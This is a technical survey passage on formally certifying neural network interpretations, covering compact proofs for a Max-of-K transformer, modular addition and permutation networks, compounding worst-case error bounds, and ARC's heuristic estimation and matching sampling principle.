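A circuit can be perfectly stable without being faithful. If a method ignored its data and always returned the same ten edges, those edges would win every vote, and the circuit would be certified for as many edits as the formula allows, whether or not the network used those edges. The certificate also holds only for one circuit-finding method with fixed settings. Méloux and colleagues found that changing EAP-IG's settings could produce circuits with almost no overlap. *CIRCUS* (2026) addresses that problem by taking a vote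 on each edge across circuits found with different settings, but its stability scores have no formal guarantee.

To certify an average score, a checker needs only the network, the explanation and the declared distributions, whether a person or a program found the explanation. To confirm that a circuit is stable, the checker has to rerun the method that found it, so this check doesn't work for circuits found by hand. On ResNet-101, the 1,000 votes took about 2.4 times as long as finding one circuit, rather than about 1,000 times as long, because the software computed each image's scores once and reused them.

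## Compact proofs: turning an explanation into a guaranteed accuracy bound

Running a network on every input proves exactly how well it performs, but usually takes too much computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explanation of the network can shorten the proof. Their compact proofs guarantee a level of performance with far less computation.

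Their long-term aim was automation. In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the same work, Gross imagined that artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow and said people would need formal proof before they could trust an automated system for finding explanations.

### The theorem and its two parts

Each theorem has the form

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b, with (l, t) drawn from D

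Here M is the network, t is an input from the declared domain D, l is the correct answer and f is the score. Gross and colleagues set f to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average score, s̄, is the network's accuracy.

The proof combines a program with an argument:

- C is a program that takes a network's weights and returns a number.
- Q is a mathematical argument that C never returns too high a number, whatever weights it receives. For every network M′ of the same design, C(M′) is at most the average score of M′.

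Running C on the actual weights gives b. The complete proof is Q plus a record of that run, so a checker has to follow Q once and can then rerun C.

The explanation guides the design of C by suggesting which parts of the computation C must compute exactly and which it can approximate. But Q can't depend on the explanation being true, because Q has to hold for every set of weights. If the explanation is wrong, C approximates something important too roughly and returns a low number, but that number is still a valid bound. Under causal scrubbing, by contrast, a false explanation can score 100%.

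Two simple programs show the range of possibilities. One always returns 0, which costs nothing and gives an uninformative, or "vacuous", bound. The other runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues judge the programs in between on two measures:

- Length is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) that C performs, along with how fast that number grows for larger networks and inputs. They ignore the length of Q, which is tiny compared with the list of weights. If a calculation is hard to do but easy to confirm, they count only the cost of confirming it.
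- Tightness is b/s̄, the guaranteed accuracy divided by the true accuracy.

To get a valid bound, C must use the worst case for everything it doesn't compute exactly. Gross and colleagues call this a pessimal ablation because it sets the unexplained parts of the network to the values that hurt performance most. If an unexplained part could raise a wrong answer's logit by up to 2, C adds the full 2 every time. Errors therefore can't cancel out the way they can in an average.

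Searching for the true worst case might take too long. C can instead search a larger set that also includes combinations no real input produces, if the worst case in that set is easier to find. The resulting bound may be lower, but it is still valid.

The theorems are about exact real numbers, but computers round. Gross and colleagues leave rounding error to future work, and they only sketch the arguments behind some of their shortest proofs.

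### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues deliberately chose a small test case. The network receives four numbers between 0 and 63, such as 12, 40, 7 and 33, and should output the largest. Each number is one token. The network has a single attention head, no MLP layers, a 32-dimensional residual stream and 8,320 weights in total. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points (seeds), each on fewer than 2.5% of the roughly 16.8 million (64⁴) possible sequences. Their average accuracy over all sequences was 99.92%.

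Only the output at the last position counts. Leaving out the small effects of position, the logits are

logits = Σᵢ Aᵢ · v(tᵢ) + u(t₄), where Aᵢ = exp a(t₄, tᵢ) / Σⱼ exp a(t₄, tⱼ)

This splits the network into three parts, each of which is a table with 64 rows and 64 columns:

- The QK circuit (for query and key) gives the attention score a, which determines how much the last token attends to each token in the sequence.
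- The OV circuit (for output and value) gives v, the effect that attending to a token has on each of the 64 logits.
- The direct path, u, carries the last token's own effect on the logits without passing through the head.

Gross and colleagues studied one of the 151 networks closely and then confirmed the pattern in the rest. The attention score rises with the size of the attended number and hardly depends on the last token. Each increase of 1 adds about 1.24 to the score, which multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The OV circuit copies the attended number, so attending to 40 raises the logit for 40 more than any other logit. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but hardly any sequences contain only such small numbers. The direct path and the position effects contribute little.

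In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 33, 40 gets more than 5,000 times as much attention as 33, and the head copies it to the output. If the sequence contains 39 instead of 33, 40 gets only about 77% of the attention. The network's answer is then correct only if the remaining 23% doesn't distort the output too much, so sequences whose largest numbers are close together are the hard part of the proof.

### From 16.8 million sequences to 179,000 cases

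The brute-force proof does not use the explanation. It runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences and gives the exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues found this feasible only for inputs of up to four numbers.

Their second proof is "cubic", meaning that its cost grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It rests on a property of attention that they call convexity. Take the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, where the right answer is 50, and pick any wrong answer. Let s be the amount by which the head favors the wrong answer over 50. Because attention takes a weighted average, s is a fraction:

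s = Σᵢ wᵢ dᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the unscaled attention to position i, and dᵢ is how much attending to the token there favors the wrong answer.

The value of s for the mixed sequence lies between its values for two simpler sequences, 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. This is because the numerator of s for the mixed sequence is a weighted average of the numerators for the simpler two, and the denominator is the same weighted average of their denominators. If the head favors 50 in both simpler sequences, it therefore also favors 50 in the mixed one. The direct path doesn't change the argument, since the last token is the same in all three.

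C can therefore check only "pure" sequences, which contain at most three distinct tokens: the largest, the last, and one other that fills the remaining places. For the order of the first three tokens, C uses the worst case instead of trying every order. That leaves about 179,000 cases.

C then converts the results back into a count of ordinary sequences. Suppose the last number is 30, and the first three places hold one 50, the largest number, and two smaller numbers. C tests 50 pure cases, one for each number smaller than 50. If 48 of them pass, C counts as correct every sequence in which both smaller numbers are among those 48. There are 3 × 48² = 6,912 of these, since the 50 can be in any of three places. C counts the other 588 sequences as wrong, although the network may get many of them right.

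Averaged over the 151 networks, the cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. For networks that take longer inputs and find the largest of 5, 10 and 20 numbers, the same approach guarantees 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4%, in under two minutes. With 20 numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate that brute force would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. They could only estimate the true accuracy of these networks by sampling, so the compact proof provides a guarantee where brute force could not.

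### Avoiding the cube

A cubic proof goes through every combination of three tokens. This takes little compute with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, but GPT-2's vocabulary has more than 10¹⁴ such combinations. A "sub-cubic" proof avoids going through them all, but has to assume the worst case more often.

The first reduction in cases relies on attention rising steeply with a number's size. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attending fully to a wrong number typically favors some wrong answer by up to about 43 logits. If that number is 1 below the largest, it gets less than a third as much attention, which reduces the harm to about 13 logits. The harm falls to about 1.1 at 3 below the largest and 0.3 at 4 below. Attending to the largest number usually favors the right answer by at least 7 logits. So when the other numbers are at least a few steps below the largest, their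 exact values hardly matter, and C can treat them all as the worst one. This leaves about 6,300 cases.

The required gap varies by case, so the producer supplies a table of gaps, most of them between 1 and 5. The simple search that Gross and colleagues used to find these gaps took longer than the brute-force proof, but it adds nothing to the length of the proof because C only checks that the gaps work. The table is a certificate, like the factor of RSA-260. Using it makes the bound somewhat looser, because C does not certify sequences whose largest numbers are too close together, which are about 6.9% of the total in this network.

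C also saves work by separating effects that occur together. The head's effect on a wrong answer depends mainly on the largest number, and the direct path's effect depends on the last number. C can therefore find the direct path's worst effect on each wrong answer first, then add it to the head's effect. Each stage takes about 64² steps, whereas adding the two effects for every combination of largest number, last number and wrong answer would take 64³.

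### The mean+diff trick

Separating effects in this way can throw away a lot. Suppose C needs the lowest possible value of f + g, where both depend on y, and g also varies by up to 1 in either direction with something else:

| | f | g | f + g |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0 | 10 ± 1 | 9 to 11 |
| y = 1 | 10 | 0 ± 1 | 9 to 11 |

The true minimum is 9. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 for f (at y = 0) and −1 for g (at y = 1). The resulting bound is −1, which is valid but far too low, because y can't be 0 and 1 at once.

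The mean+diff trick splits g into its average for each y, written ḡ(y), and the deviation from that average:

min (f + g) ≥ min ( f + ḡ(y) ) + min ( g − ḡ(y) )

The average of g is 10 when y = 0 and 0 when y = 1, so f + ḡ(y) is 10 in both rows. g falls at most 1 below these averages, so the bound is 10 − 1 = 9, which is the true minimum. C still uses at most two variables at a time.

The trick works well when g depends strongly on y and only weakly on everything else. The producer can use an explanation to predict where this will happen. In the network, the last token has little influence on attention or on the direct path, so C can average over the last token and assume the worst case only for the small deviations.

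### Compressing the tables

Even the 64-by-64 table of attention scores takes work to compute, because it is the product of four matrices. But if the explanation is right, the score depends almost entirely on the attended number, so the table is close to "rank one". This means that each entry is nearly the product of one number for its row and one for its column. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any matrix into rank-one pieces in order of size. Across the 151 networks, the largest piece of this table was about 620 times the size of the next.

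C can compute the largest pieces exactly and bound the rest. The most useful bound was the "max row-diff" trick. For a product of two matrices A and B, it limits how far apart two entries in the same row can be:

max over r, i, j of (AB)ᵣᵢ − (AB)ᵣⱼ ≤ max over r of Σₖ |Aᵣₖ| · max over i, j of (Bₖᵢ − Bₖⱼ)

C can compute the right-hand side without multiplying the matrices. In the closely studied network, the leftover part of the table could change the difference between two attention scores by at most about 0.33, while the best version of the trick guarantees a limit of 1.0. That limit is loose but still usable, because increasing the attended number by 1 raises its attention score by about 1.2. With more components, these worst-case errors can grow until the accuracy bound is vacuous.

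### What each shortcut costs

Gross and colleagues combined their shortcuts into 102 proof strategies and ran them on all 151 networks. The table gives average results for some of the strategies.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 34.9% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
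| Compressed attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Compressed attention scores and direct path | 61.0% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Same, with errors bounded by SVD alone | 0.0003% | 2²² | 2¹³ |

The figure for brute force looks high. One run of a network this small on four tokens should take roughly 2¹⁶ operations, so running all 2²⁴ sequences would take about 2⁴⁰. Even then, brute force would take about 30,000 times as many operations as the cubic proof.

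Going from the cubic to the sub-cubic proof saves much less computation. The sub-cubic proof needs a sixteenth as much as the cubic one, but its accuracy guarantee is 25 percentage points lower. Proofs that compress the tables save no computation here because the network is too small. They would help only in a network with a much larger vocabulary.

The bound in the last row is vacuous in practice because it guarantees right answers on only about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. Replacing the SVD bound with the row-diff trick raises the guarantee to 61% for the same network and explanation.

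These averages assume that every sequence is equally likely. A checker who expects a different distribution can reweight the results, because C bounds the accuracy separately for each group of sequences. A guarantee of 95.3% is less useful against someone who chooses inputs to make the network fail, because they may find a failure among the 4.7% of sequences it doesn't cover.

### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

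The last column of the table gives the unexplained dimensionality, Gross and colleagues' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It is the number of free values needed to describe the network's behaviour, assuming the network has the structure the proof describes. Brute force treats the network as a lookup table with 64 logits for each of 64⁴ sequences, which makes 64⁵ = 2³⁰ free values. The cubic proof needs three tables of 64 × 64 values and two small ones for position, for a total of 12,800, or roughly 2¹⁴.

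Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call this correlation suggestive, and most of it comes from the large drop in unexplained dimensions between the brute-force proof and the others. The network has only 8,320 weights, or about 2¹³, so listing them all would describe its behaviour with fewer values than the cubic proof's tables. By this measure, the cubic proof explains a great deal compared with a lookup table but nothing compared with the weights.

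The parts of the proof that Gross and colleagues could not shorten are better evidence. They found no way to bound the OV circuit without multiplying out its full table. They link this to a gap in their understanding, since they know that the head copies 64 tokens through a 32-dimensional space but not how. Knowing what the head does was enough to check the table, but they still had to compute it.

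Researchers can also learn about the network from a proof. Replacing every row of the direct path's table with the average row hardly changed the bound, so the direct path's effect hardly depends on the last token. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

### Do faithful explanations give tighter bounds?

To test this, Gross and colleagues compared networks in which the rank-one description of the attention scores was more or less accurate. They measured its accuracy by the ratio between the largest and second-largest pieces of the table. For proofs that bound the leftover with SVD, the fitted line was

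b/s̄ = 0.44 + 0.00020 × ratio

Networks with a ratio 100 higher had bounds about two percentage points tighter. The ratio accounted for 41% of the variation among networks, and 22% to 42% in the experiments with longer inputs. The trend was less clear with other ways of bounding the leftover.

This result partly follows from the method. The SVD bound is proportional to the size of the largest leftover piece, and the ratio is high when that piece is relatively small, so a higher ratio should come with a tighter guarantee. The experiment also compares one explanation across many networks. It doesn't test choosing between two explanations of one network, which a checker would more often have to do.

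Across all the strategies, the relationship reverses, and proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. More understanding allows more compression, which usually loses information. Brute force uses no understanding and gives the tightest bound, so comparing tightness is informative only for proofs of similar length.

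### From a good bound to a good explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use this trade-off in their account of what makes an explanation good. They treat the tightness of the bound as a measure of accuracy and the shortness of the proof as a measure of simplicity. They consider one explanation better than another if it allows a tighter bound at the same length or a shorter proof of the same bound. Simplicity matters because a complete record of a network's computation is accurate, causal and testable but explains very little. They find compact proofs promising because the method accounts for many of the virtues they list at once. Jaburi also contributed to one of the proofs by Gross and colleagues. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) likewise describes the trade-off as a principled measure of an explanation's quality, but notes that researchers have so far had to write such proofs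 by hand.

Each shortcut in C works well only if the weights have a certain property. Averaging over the last token, for example, gives a good bound only if the last token matters little. A tight bound from a short proof is therefore evidence for the properties that C relies on. It doesn't support anything else the producer says about the network, because the same program would give the same bound even with a false explanation attached.

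The cubic proof guarantees 95.3% accuracy without using the claims that attention rises with size or that the head copies. It needs only the split into three parts, the convexity of attention, and the fact that position matters little. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that a bound generally has to rest on a causal explanation to be more than vacuous. That is true of the shortest proofs in this experiment, but the cubic proof uses very little of such an explanation. Gross and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that most of their proofs reveal little about what the network is doing until they reach the compression of the attention scores.

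Even that step leaves out the part of the explanation a person would find most informative, that attention rises steadily with the number. It requires only that the table be nearly rank one. Gross and colleagues point out that the proof doesn't need the steady rise, so an automated search for compact proofs can't be expected to supply it. This matters if the metric is used as an optimization target, which Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides of a talk on the method, gives as one reason to want such a metric. A system rewarded for short, tight proofs would learn to find whatever shortens the calculation, and would produce a readable account of the network only as a by-product, if at all.

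A weak bound is also hard to interpret. For the same networks and with about the same compute, the sub-cubic proof guarantees 34.9% accuracy without the mean+diff trick and 70.2% with it. The trick is a piece of algebra that exploits a known fact about the last token, and a producer could easily have missed it. A checker who saw only the 34.9% bound might conclude that the explanation was poor, when nobody had yet found a good way to use it in a proof.

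## Larger networks: MLP layers, compounding error and estimates without proof

The Max-of-K network has one attention head and no MLP layers, whereas the MLP layers of GPT-2 small contain about twice as many weights as its attention layers. MLP layers are also harder to summarise. A chain of matrix multiplications equals multiplication by a single matrix, but not when a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, comes between the matrices. A compact proof about an MLP layer therefore needs some other way to avoid running every input. Two 2024 papers co-written by Jason Gross describe one for small networks trained on mathematical tasks.

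### Addition as numerical integration

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. These networks always attend equally to both numbers, so the nonlinear computation happens in the 512 neurons of the MLP layer.

Earlier researchers had explained what happens before and after that layer. The network places the two numbers on a circle, like hours on a clock face, and averages their positions, which gives a point at the angle halfway between them. The MLP layer doubles this angle to get the angle of the sum. The network does this on several circles at once, and the numbers go round each circle at a different speed, called its frequency. Researchers knew that the layer doubles the angle only from trying all 3,481 inputs.

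Yip and colleagues worked out how it does so. Each neuron works mainly at one frequency. It responds most strongly when the halfway angle matches an angle of its own, and it raises the logits of answers at twice that angle. The neurons' own angles lie roughly evenly around the circle. With infinitely many such neurons, their combined effect would be an integral:

∫ ReLU( cos(u + φ) ) · cos(v + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(2u − v), for φ from −π to π

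Here u is the halfway angle, v is the angle of a possible answer, and φ sets a neuron's angle. The right-hand side is largest when v = 2u, which is the angle of the correct answer. In a real network, each neuron acts as a rectangle, and the rectangles together approximate the area under the curve.

To turn this explanation into a bound, Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear half, which is easy to compress, and an absolute value, which is hard. The absolute value's curve never has a slope above 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's own angle, it differs from the top of that neuron's rectangle by at most 2d. The bound on the total error is the sum of these differences plus a second term for neurons whose output angle isn't exactly double their input angle. The calculation uses the neurons' angles and weights but not the two numbers being added, so one pass over the neurons covers every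 input.

That takes a number of steps roughly proportional to 512 + 59, whereas running 512 neurons on 3,481 inputs takes about 1.8 million evaluations. The resulting limit is loose. In the main network, the actual error was 3% to 5% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency, while the guaranteed limit was 48% to 70%. Much of the error cancels because places where the rectangles overlap lie next to places where they leave gaps. Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to account for this.

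They trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron had the same main frequency for its input and its output, as the explanation requires. These 100 networks used 358 frequencies between them, and in 82% of those cases all the actual errors were below 10%. The median guaranteed limit in these cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound.

A checker can't conclude from this how often a network is right. The limits are on the error in the MLP layer's calculation, and an error of 40% could easily favor a wrong answer. They also leave out a weaker signal that most neurons carry at twice their main frequency. That signal matters when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of a circle, because their average is then close to the center and its angle is hard to read. The formula without this signal accounts for 86% of the variation in the main network's logits. A rival formula, which fits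 the combined signals better, accounts for 98%.

### Multiplying permutations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) obtained guarantees of accuracy for networks with one hidden layer. Each network receives two permutations of five objects and should output the permutation that has the same effect as applying both in succession. Five objects have 120 permutations, so there are 14,400 possible inputs.

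Two earlier papers had explained this kind of network differently. One proposed that it multiplies matrices representing the permutations, and the other that each neuron sorts permutations into classes called cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found structure that both had missed. Permuting five objects is equivalent to rearranging five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four-dimensional space, just as permuting four objects can be pictured as turning or reflecting a tetrahedron. Each neuron's weights correspond to a pair of these points, and a complete circuit covers all 25 pairs.

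If the circuit is complete, the logit for a candidate answer z on inputs x and y depends only on the combination

x⁻¹ · z · y⁻¹

where x⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes x. For the correct answer, this combination always equals "change nothing". The correct answer therefore gets the same logit on all 14,400 inputs, and the wrong answers get the same set of logits in a different order. Running a perfect network of this kind on one input is enough to know how it does on all of them.

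Real networks only approximate this, so the proof has to measure the gap:

1. The producer labels each neuron with the points it is supposed to correspond to.
2. The checker's program uses these labels to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
3. One run of the idealised network gives the margin by which the correct answer beats the best wrong one.
4. For each input, the program computes a limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones.
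5. It counts an input as correct if the margin is larger than that limit.

The labels are a certificate. If they are wrong, the idealised network will be far from the real one, which will lower the guaranteed accuracy.

The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every input. The saving should be larger for larger groups of permutations, since the program's work grows with the square of the number of permutations, while the work of running every input grows with the cube. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 trained networks. The guarantees clustered near 100% and at 0%, averaging 50.4%, although the networks' true accuracy averaged 100%.

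Many of the failures had a clear cause. Some networks lacked neurons for certain pairs of points, and in others, a set of weights that should have been the same for every pair varied. Among the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The failed proofs thus led the researchers to networks they had not understood.

Ablation-style tests had been less informative. The results of a series of interventions had seemed compatible with the coset explanation, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which that explanation can't be true and got results in the same direction. When they turned the coset explanation into a proof, it guaranteed only 0% accuracy for every network. They don't treat the 0% result as strong evidence against the explanation, because their proof may have made worse assumptions than it needed to.

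### From toy algorithms to sparse features

Both proofs depend on knowing almost the whole algorithm. For language models, researchers more often have a list of features. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and a crosscoder does this for several layers with one shared dictionary.

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines how a crosscoder trained on every layer could, in principle, lead to a compact proof. Interactions between features introduce error into such a proof, so the size of the error also measures how strongly the features interact. The procedure is meant as a way to automate these proofs. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens* (2026) has a related aim, but it builds a simpler predictor from sparse-autoencoder features and uses it to bound a language model's expected loss on new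 data. This bound is closer to a statistical certificate than to a compact proof.

### Why worst-case error compounds

Suppose that a producer replaces each layer of a deep network with a simpler surrogate, and that every surrogate is accurate. The whole chain may still be inaccurate, because each layer receives the errors of the layers before it and can enlarge them. A standard bound limits the total:

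‖F̂(x) − F(x)‖ ≤ Σᵢ εᵢ · ∏ⱼ₍ⱼ﹥ᵢ₎ Lⱼ

F is the original network and F̂ is the chain of surrogates. The number εᵢ limits the error that surrogate i adds, and Lⱼ is the most that layer j can stretch the distance between two inputs. The error from layer i passes through every later layer, so the bound multiplies it by all their stretching factors. (Andric's BlockCert includes a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.)

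With twelve layers, ε = 0.01 and L = 2, the total is

0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2¹¹) = 0.01 × 4,095 ≈ 41

About half of this total comes from the first layer, whose error doubles eleven times. Every surrogate would need an error below 0.00025 to bring the total below 1. With 24 layers instead of 12, the total would be about 168,000.

The εᵢ also have to hold for the activations that the surrogates produce, not just for those of the original network, so a producer can't establish them by measuring each surrogate separately on the original network's activations.

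Real errors usually grow much less than this, because the bound assumes that each error points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. For example, a layer that doubles distances along one direction out of 768 and leaves the other 767 unchanged has an L of 2, but an error in a random direction typically grows by only 0.2%. A proof that relies on this smaller growth must show that the errors avoid the stretched direction.

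Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a single-layer network when they approximated each of the matrices behind its attention scores separately. The table gives limits on how much everything left over, taken together, can change the difference between two attention scores in their main network.

| Method | Limit |
|---|---|
| Actual value, found by multiplying everything out | 0.33 |
| Bound each matrix by its largest singular value, then multiply | 7.6 |
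| Apply the row-diff trick one matrix at a time | 17 |
| Bound each matrix by the sum of its squared entries, then multiply | 480 |

The last method uses the square root of each sum, called the Frobenius norm. The attention scores of the numbers 0 and 63 differ by only about 78, so a leftover of up to 480 could reverse any preference the head has, which makes the resulting guarantee vacuous. With a limit of 17, the average guarantee across the 151 networks was 32%, compared with 67.5% for a method that multiplies some of the matrices together first.

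Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless noise. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation, or at least none that people could read, of why small errors don't add up. In one check, they replaced the leftover parts with random numbers of similar size. The limit came out at about 0.23 on average, much closer to the true 0.33 than anything they could prove with little computation. But it was still too low, so the leftovers weren't entirely random. They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

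### The presumption of independence

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the Max-of-K proofs, has pursued that idea since 2022. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians often use informally. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

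E[XY] ≈ E[X] · E[Y]

Near 10,000, for example, about one number in 9.2 is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, both would be true for about one number in 85, so we would expect 1.2 such pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four. The difference is partly chance, but the two statements are also related. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which makes it twice as likely to be prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

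The same rule also predicts 1.2 pairs in which x and x + 1 are both prime. The right answer is zero, because one of two neighbouring numbers is always even. Because a rule that gave a reasonable first estimate can be badly wrong on the second, Christiano and colleagues treat such an estimate as open to revision whenever somebody points out a connection that it leaves out.

A proof checker accepts a proof, accepts a disproof, or stays undecided. The "heuristic estimator" that Christiano and colleagues want would always give a best guess. Its input would be a set of arguments rather than a single one, because a later argument can overturn an earlier one. They list six properties it should have, such as being unaffected by irrelevant arguments, and in 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. They also don't expect every valid argument to improve the estimate, so a producer who chooses which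 arguments to submit might be able to shift the estimate in their favor using only valid arguments.

### The matching sampling principle

Random sampling is the obvious alternative to such an estimate, and it works well for common events but badly for rare ones. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a detector that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Finding one by sampling would take around 10¹⁸ runs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately. This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

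ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that structure can always do at least as well as sampling. For every network design M there should be an estimator, and for every choice of weights there should be an explanation, not much longer than the weights themselves, such that

( estimate − E[M(x)] )² ≤ ε² · Var[M(x)]

in about the time of 1/ε² runs of the network. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimator may take as long as 10,000 runs, and its typical error has to be within 1% of the standard deviation of the network's output. Sampling achieves the same.

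This version has a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. In the version ARC endorses, the network has a second input, and the estimator has to do well on average when that input is random. A short explanation can't contain the answers for every value of the second input.

The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which ARC describes but can't yet define formally. It must never assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose we would expect a network's average output to be 0 from its known structure, but it outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for those 100 inputs and 0 for all the others, until somebody supplied a reason why the network always outputs 1.

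ARC aims only to match sampling because some networks contain randomness that nobody can explain, and on those an estimator can't do much better than trying inputs. It expects a method that never does worse than sampling to do far better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The claim is ambitious because it would imply, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

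### Random MLPs

In May 2026, ARC published a case in which using a network's structure is clearly more efficient than sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) considered MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their method estimates a particular network's average output from its weights, without running the network on any inputs.

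The method works through the network one layer at a time. If a neuron receives a normally distributed value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. The method calculates this average for every neuron, along with how the neurons' values vary together (their covariances), and uses them to describe the input to the next layer. Means and covariances describe a normal distribution completely, but activations in later layers are not exactly normal, so the method also tracks higher-order statistics, called cumulants, which measure the departure from normality. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order K takes more computation and, in wide enough networks, gives a smaller error.

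For a network of width n and a fixed number of layers, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that the best version needs time proportional to n/ε², where ε is the target error, while sampling needs time proportional to n²/ε². The theorem assumes that ε is small enough and that the activation functions are polynomials instead of ReLU. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, they compared squared errors at equal compute.

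| Hidden layers | Result against sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | Squared error about 1,000 times smaller |
| 4 | Squared error about 10 to 100 times smaller |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once K reaches 4 |

A squared error 1,000 times smaller means a typical error about 32 times smaller. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but in the current software, operations that hardly affect this count take up most of the running time.

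The method is especially good at estimating the probabilities of rare events. One test concerned the probability that a value in the last layer exceeds 3. Using about as much compute as 5,700 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event.

### What is known for trained networks

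These guarantees apply only to networks with random weights, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues list trained MLPs as an open problem. Training creates relationships among the weights that a calculation for typical random weights would miss. They used their estimates to train a small MLP to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates become less reliable as the weights stop being random.

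Before that, ARC had reported partial progress on a network with a very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained. Tracking low-order cumulants isn't expected to work there, since training can make the high-order ones large. Instead, the explanation would summarize the function the network computes, and the estimator would use that summary to calculate the cumulants by summing an infinite series. ARC had not yet found an efficient way to compute this sum in general.

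*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which structure has to be found and then passed to an estimator. It warns that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Real data are also difficult because nobody can write down a formula for the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples because nothing has shaped them to look good to a model's developers, as training may have done to the model itself.

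### Giving up proof and readability

Unlike a compact proof, an estimate from structure can be wrong by any amount if the explanation overlooks one connection, as with the neighbouring primes. ARC accepts this because accounting for the structure somebody has noticed is usually far easier than ruling out every possible coincidence, as a proof must. The Max-of-K results suggest that the difference is large even in a one-layer network. Sampling doesn't give a proof either, and it doesn't help with catastrophes too rare to appear in the sample.

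ARC expects the explanation to be written in a formal language, as long as the network's list of weights, and possibly just as incomprehensible. It reasons that trained networks probably contain structures too complex for anyone to understand in full, so any explanation people can read will be partial. ARC wants a number, such as the probability of a catastrophic output, that developers can then train the model to reduce. An algorithm can compute this number from the explanation even if no one understands it. The number might satisfy a regulator who wants to know how often a model fails to refuse dangerous requests, but it wouldn't satisfy one who wants to know why the model refuses them.

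A third concession, that the estimator doesn't verify the explanation it receives, matters more for independent checking. ARC defends this for the version of the principle in which a second algorithm tracks training and produces the explanation as the network develops. If that algorithm works, its estimates are accurate on average over the randomness of training, even if nobody verifies each explanation. Some true explanations would also be impossible to verify quickly, such as the statement that training tried a huge number of random networks and kept the unluckiest.

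Checkers may have to watch the training for another reason. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a producer scrambled a network this way, a checker with only the finished weights could learn no more from them than from running it.

The explanation therefore has to come from someone who observed the training, normally the producer. A checker could test the estimates for common outputs by sampling, but not those for rare ones. ARC estimates that requiring explanations the estimator can verify would multiply the estimator's running time by the number of weights, about 124 million for GPT-2 small. Alternatively, the checker could rerun the explaining algorithm on a trustworthy record of the training. ARC allows that algorithm about as much computation as the training itself.

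## Using neural network verifiers to certify circuits and features

A neural network verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a property that the output should have. It then proves that the property holds for every input in the region, finds a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Unlike a compact proof, it doesn't require people to devise a new mathematical argument for each kind of network. It gives proofs, which the Alignment Research Center's estimators don't, but it covers far fewer inputs than they do, often just one image or sentence and slight variations on it.

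### Bounding one neuron

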